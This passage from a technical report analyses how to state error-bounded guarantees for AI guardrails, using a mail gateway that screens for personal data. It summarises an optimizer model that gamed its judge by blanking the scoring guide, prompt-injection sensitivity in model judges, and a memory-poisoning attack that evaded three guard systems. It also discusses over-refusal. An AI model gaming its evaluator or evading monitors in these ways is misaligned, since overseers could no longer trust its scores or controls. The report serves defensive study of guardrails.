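Suppose the 400 test documents were a random sample of the documents with personal data that owners had tried to send to unapproved recipients. Suppose also that the gateway locks a sender out permanently after three denials. The company could then write:

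- **P1.** "The gateway allows no request from a user whose access is revoked, whatever score the classifier returns. This assumes that the list of revoked users is current and that every sender has a user record."
- **P2.** "Only a document's owner can send it to an unapproved recipient, whatever score the classifier returns. This assumes that our ownership records and our list of approved recipients are correct."
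- **P3.** "When owners try to send documents containing personal data to unapproved recipients, the gateway lets through at most 2.3 per cent on the first attempt, with 95 per cent confidence. If senders resend the same documents unchanged until the lockout, it lets through at most 6.9 per cent. We have no figure for documents that senders reword after a denial or write to deceive the classifier."

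The statements for P1 and P2 hold for any number of requests. The statement for P3 is a rate, so the number of leaks depends on the volume of mail. If owners make 1,000 such attempts a year, a miss rate of 2.3 per cent would mean about 23 leaks a year on first attempts alone. Some companies would accept 2.3 per cent but not 23 leaks, so it helps to give both figures.

### What to include

The short version of P3 needs a fuller record behind it, which an auditor can check. For the mail gateway it might be:

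| Part | Entry for P3 |
|---|---|
| Property | No personal data, as defined in the labelling instructions, reaches an unapproved recipient |
| Versions | The policy set, the classifier, the threshold of 0.5 and the text extractor |
| Proved for every classifier | Nothing goes to an unapproved recipient unless its score is below 0.5 |
| Population tested | Documents with personal data that owners tried to send to unapproved recipients |
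| Miss bound | 4 misses in 400, so at most 2.3%, with 95% confidence |
| Horizon | Three attempts by one sender with one document, so at most 6.9% |
| Dependence | Test documents assumed independent of one another; nothing assumed about repeated runs on one document |
| What the sender may change | Nothing in the document |
| When it lapses | A new version of any component, a new threshold or lockout rule, a change in the mail, or a fixed expiry date |

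The horizon entry is 6.9 per cent rather than 6.7 because the company hasn't tested whether the classifier's runs on the same document are independent.

The entry on what the sender may change matters most if some senders are hostile. If 5 per cent of the violating requests come from someone who has found a wording that always gets past the gateway, its miss rate is at least 5 per cent, even if it missed nothing in the test on ordinary mail.

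*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) recommends replacing "never output X" with a tolerated error rate, for a stated use and adversary, when X is defined by meaning or effect. Its main theorem is that if a language model can produce every possible text, a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. The theorem doesn't rule out a perfect filter for the mail gateway. If the gateway accepts only documents of up to 20 pages, the number of possible documents is finite, and the paper shows that a perfect filter then exists in principle for any fixed set of forbidden texts. The company's difficulty is that nobody has defined which texts are forbidden.

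They would add the name of whoever can challenge or suspend the arrangement. For the gateway, that person could switch off rule B when the statement lapses and keep it off until a new test is complete.

### Kinds of guarantee

The methods in the earlier sections give guarantees of different kinds, and each fails for different reasons.

| The guarantee holds | Example | Assumption | What voids it |
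|---|---|---|---|
| For every classifier | P1, P2 and P3′ | Attributes are correct and requests fit the schema | An edited rule or an outdated revocation list |
| For every distribution a model can report | P3″, the version about reported probabilities | All the probabilities come from one joint distribution | Adding a separately trained model |
| For every permitted change to a document | The classifier still flags it after any six edits | The deployed classifier is the one analysed | A seventh edit or a new model |
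| For every way errors can coincide | A risk of at most 0.300 for the redacted file | Each error rate is right for the current files | Work on files where a tool fails more often |
| At one threshold, with 95% confidence | At most 2.3% of violating documents get through | Test documents are independent draws from the mail covered | A new model or threshold, or different mail |
| On average over calibration samples | A 5% miss rate from conformal risk control | Calibration and future violations are exchangeable | New kinds of violation, or rewording after a denial |
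| Over several attempts | At most 6.9% in three attempts | The bound for one attempt also covers later ones | A reworded document, or a colleague who also tries |
| On this test set | 4 misses in 400 | The labels are correct | A labelling error |

A claim that combines several of these guarantees depends on all their assumptions. The rewritten P3 uses the proof that holds for every classifier, the bound at one threshold and the bound over several attempts, so it becomes void if someone edits a rule, retrains the model or rewords a document. The result on the test set is the hardest to void, but it doesn't cover documents outside that set.

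### Ray's reporting standard

Ray proposes a minimum standard for anyone who reports results for a runtime guardrail. The report should state:

1. the policy language, the predicates whose answers the gate takes as given, and the metadata it trusts;
2. the target miss rate and false-block rate, rather than only a summary of how well the classifier ranks cases;
3. whether the agent can see that the gate has blocked it, with paired reruns that could reveal changed behaviour;
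4. the calibration population, the claim of exchangeability and the robustness margin behind any certificate.

An experiment by Ray supports asking for the metadata. Ray showed each of 123 tool calls to a judge twice with identical text, changing only whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool's output. A 7-billion-parameter judge gave the unauthorised version the higher score in 96.7 per cent of pairs, counting ties as half. The figure was 56.1 per cent for a 3-billion-parameter judge and 50 per cent, which is chance, for a half-billion-parameter one. A guarantee for the largest judge therefore depends on the source label being right, so a reader needs to know who writes that label.

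The guarantee should state two error rates, the share of violations missed and the share of harmless documents blocked, because a single summary figure can hide large differences between classifiers. In a hypothetical example, two classifiers both score 0.9, meaning that each ranks a random violation above a random harmless document 90 per cent of the time. The first ranks a tenth of violations below every harmless document and the rest above, so the gateway has to block all harmless documents to keep its miss rate within 5 per cent. The second ranks a tenth of harmless documents above every violation and the rest below, so the gateway can catch every violation while blocking only 10 per cent of harmless documents.

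The record for P3 above is missing a false-block rate, which it needs because a gateway that blocks everything meets any miss bound. The company's 400 test documents all contain personal data, so it has to test harmless documents too to measure this rate. Even correct blocks can do harm. If a manager tries to send an injured employee's allergies to a hospital that isn't on the approved list, the policy requires the gateway to block the message. Amer and colleagues argue for this reason that an assurance should describe what a restriction excludes and not assume that erring toward blocking is safe.

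Ray's list doesn't require a report to include the model's version, the number of decisions covered, or an expiry date. It also doesn't require the report to state whether a bound holds for the threshold in use or only on average over calibration samples. The example with 400 calibration documents showed that these two guarantees differ greatly.

### Biometric login as a precedent

Login by fingerprint or face has the same problem. The system compares a new measurement with a stored one and accepts it if they are similar enough, so an impostor sometimes gets in. The share of impostor comparisons that match is the false match rate, which corresponds to the gateway's miss rate. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards institute, set these limits:

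| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| False match rate | 1 in 10,000 or better, for every demographic group |
| Rejections of the right person | Should be below 5% |
| Success rate of prepared attacks, such as a photograph or fake finger | Should be below 7% |
| Consecutive failures before delays begin | 5, or 10 if the system detects fake samples |
| Delay before each further attempt | At least 30 seconds |
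| Consecutive failures before biometric login is disabled | 50, or 100 if the system detects fake samples |

Testers must follow the international standard ISO/IEC 19795-1 and measure the false match rate on "zero-effort" impostors, who present their own face or finger. The groups tested must include those defined by sex and skin tone where these traits affect performance. A single fixed threshold must work for every group, much as the mail company could use the lowest of the thresholds it calculated for different kinds of document.

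Because the number of attempts is limited, the false match rate also gives a bound on the probability that an impostor ever gets in. By the union bound, the probability that a zero-effort impostor gets in is at most 0.05 per cent within 5 attempts and at most 0.5 per cent within 50. These bounds don't cover prepared attacks, whose permitted success rate is up to 700 times the false match rate. The mail company could likewise publish one miss rate for ordinary senders and another for people trying to beat the classifier.

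NIST used to allow a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*, the stricter limit reflects better technology and brings the rules closer to those of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies biometric products. The change log in FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) shows that a 2017 draft set a confidence interval of 80 per cent and a minimum of 245 test subjects. Those 245 people form 29,890 different pairs, and about 30,000 independent comparisons without a false match would show a rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence. The pairs aren't fully independent, though, because each person appears in 244 of them. The mail company can't multiply its test cases this way, because pairing old violating documents doesn't make new ones.

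NIST recommends resetting the count of failures after a successful login. This adds no risk of a first break-in, because an impostor who logs in has already succeeded. In the mail gateway, however, resetting the count after any delivered message let the sender retry the forbidden document without limit.

NIST allows biometrics for login only together with a physical authenticator, such as a phone or security key, and requires a non-biometric alternative. Two of its reasons are that the false match rate doesn't account for active impersonation, and that biometric comparison is probabilistic while the other factors are deterministic. Rule B also has a deterministic condition, which is that the sender must own the document. This limits who can leak personal data, but it isn't a second check on whether the document contains any.

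### The dispute over the word "guarantee"

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) argues that only deterministic checks should have the final say, and that a model acting as a judge should be "demoted from oracle to advisor". Wahi ran systems in which one model, the optimizer, repeatedly rewrote another model's instructions to improve its results. In an early prototype, the second model rated code from 1 to 5. The optimizer replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder, so the second model returned text without ratings, and the software filled in a 3 each time. Since 3 was closer to the human average than the original ratings were, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the broken instructions.

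Wahi concludes that a search process seeks out an evaluator's errors. A sender who rewords a document after each denial is likewise searching for the gateway's errors. But deterministic code also contributed to this failure by silently replacing a missing rating with a default, as some gateways do with missing scores. In Wahi's later design, a change needs both a model's approval and a pass from mechanical checks, so the model can't overrule a mechanical rejection. Cedar's forbid rules work the same way. The guarantee then covers only what the mechanical checks test, and Wahi concedes that model judges "remain the only scalable option for semantic evaluation".

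Other sources on this side emphasise attackers. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) argues that an attacker can't "convince" a deterministic evaluator outside the model to ignore its rules. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advises designers to focus on deterministic safeguards that constrain a system's actions, because some risk of prompt injection will always remain. These arguments are strong for P1 and P2. For P3, an attacker can succeed even while Cedar follows its rules, by getting the classifier to return a low score.

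*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) provides the best experimental evidence for deterministic checks. They tested an airline customer-service agent whose tools carried out any well-formed command, even if the airline's policy forbade it. Of the failures, 78 per cent left the database in the wrong state without any error message. Four small programs that checked each command against the database before it ran raised the share of successful tasks from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent. When they repeated the experiment with new random seeds, the gain was almost the same.

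Reddy and colleagues claim a guarantee only about the actions the checks block, not about the whole task. The checks cover only rules that a program can decide from the database, such as whether a booking is eligible for cancellation. A deterministic check can give the same wrong answer every time. One of the four checks was right all 161 times it blocked a command, but another was right only 5 per cent of the time. If a check crashes, the system lets the command through, so even this narrow guarantee assumes that the checks run without errors.

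By contrast, Solko-Breslin and colleagues argue that a deterministic monitor must apply an ad hoc threshold to use an uncertain predicate, and that this can hide a high combined risk, as in their press-release example. They consider probabilistic verification necessary for conditions that use such predicates.

*PL-Guard* (Chatterji and Wang, 2026) provides some evidence that probabilistic rules can help. A language model estimates the probability of each fact that matters to the policy, and a logic program combines the estimates. On XSTest, a benchmark of safe and unsafe prompts, this cut a model's compliance with unsafe requests from 22.0 to 0.5 per cent, while a model judge cut it to 6.0 per cent. However, the system also refused 14.4 per cent of safe requests, compared with 5.2 per cent for the judge. The results therefore don't show which would allow less unsafe compliance if both refused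 the same share of safe requests. Another language model graded the responses, so its errors affect all these figures.

Supporters of deterministic guarantees can reply that a measured error rate is of little use against an attacker. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that attackers cannot influence tool failures. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) describes an attack that splits a forbidden instruction into pieces, mixes them with harmless text and stores them in an agent's memory. The attack got past all three specialised guard systems tested, each of which relied on language models.

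Those who favour a probabilistic guarantee can reply that formal rules have error rates too, because someone has to translate the intention into a rule and supply the facts. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, language models translated plain English into a formal planning language with the right meaning only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of the time. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) applied deterministic rules to facts extracted from 16 software tools, half of them malicious, and judged 88 per cent correctly. In a separate test of 20 requests to use such tools, neither the rules nor a language model with the same facts and full instructions made a mistake. Twenty correct answers are compatible with an error rate of up to 14 per cent, so the test could not show whether one was more accurate than the other.

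Baracaldo takes a position in between. She would use deterministic enforcement wherever the policy is concrete, and accept stochastic enforcement where the policy is vague and nothing better exists. She doesn't count instructions in a prompt as enforcement. Her example shows that it can be hard to tell concrete policies from vague ones. She classes "remove SSN and names" as a concrete policy that pattern matching can enforce. That works for US social security numbers, which have a fixed format, but a pattern can't reliably recognise names.

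The mail company can apply Baracaldo's advice by splitting P3. A forbid rule could block any document that matches a pattern for social security numbers, and the company could then prove that no extracted text matching the pattern reaches an unapproved recipient. The classifier would handle the remaining kinds of personal data, with a measured miss rate.

The evidence on both sides is weak. Dantas and colleagues gave the lowest certainty rating to seven of the nine main claims in their review of safety methods for agents. They expect further studies to change the figures substantially.

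The company can make the gateway strictly deterministic by removing rule B. P3 then holds exactly, but the gateway also blocks all harmless mail to unapproved recipients. The company could instead require a person to approve each such message, using the classifier's output as advice, but people have a miss rate too. The testers in Anthropic's study refused only about one dangerous command in seven. If the company decides by content which mail may go to unapproved recipients, its guarantee for P3 will include an error rate, whether a person or a model reads the mail.
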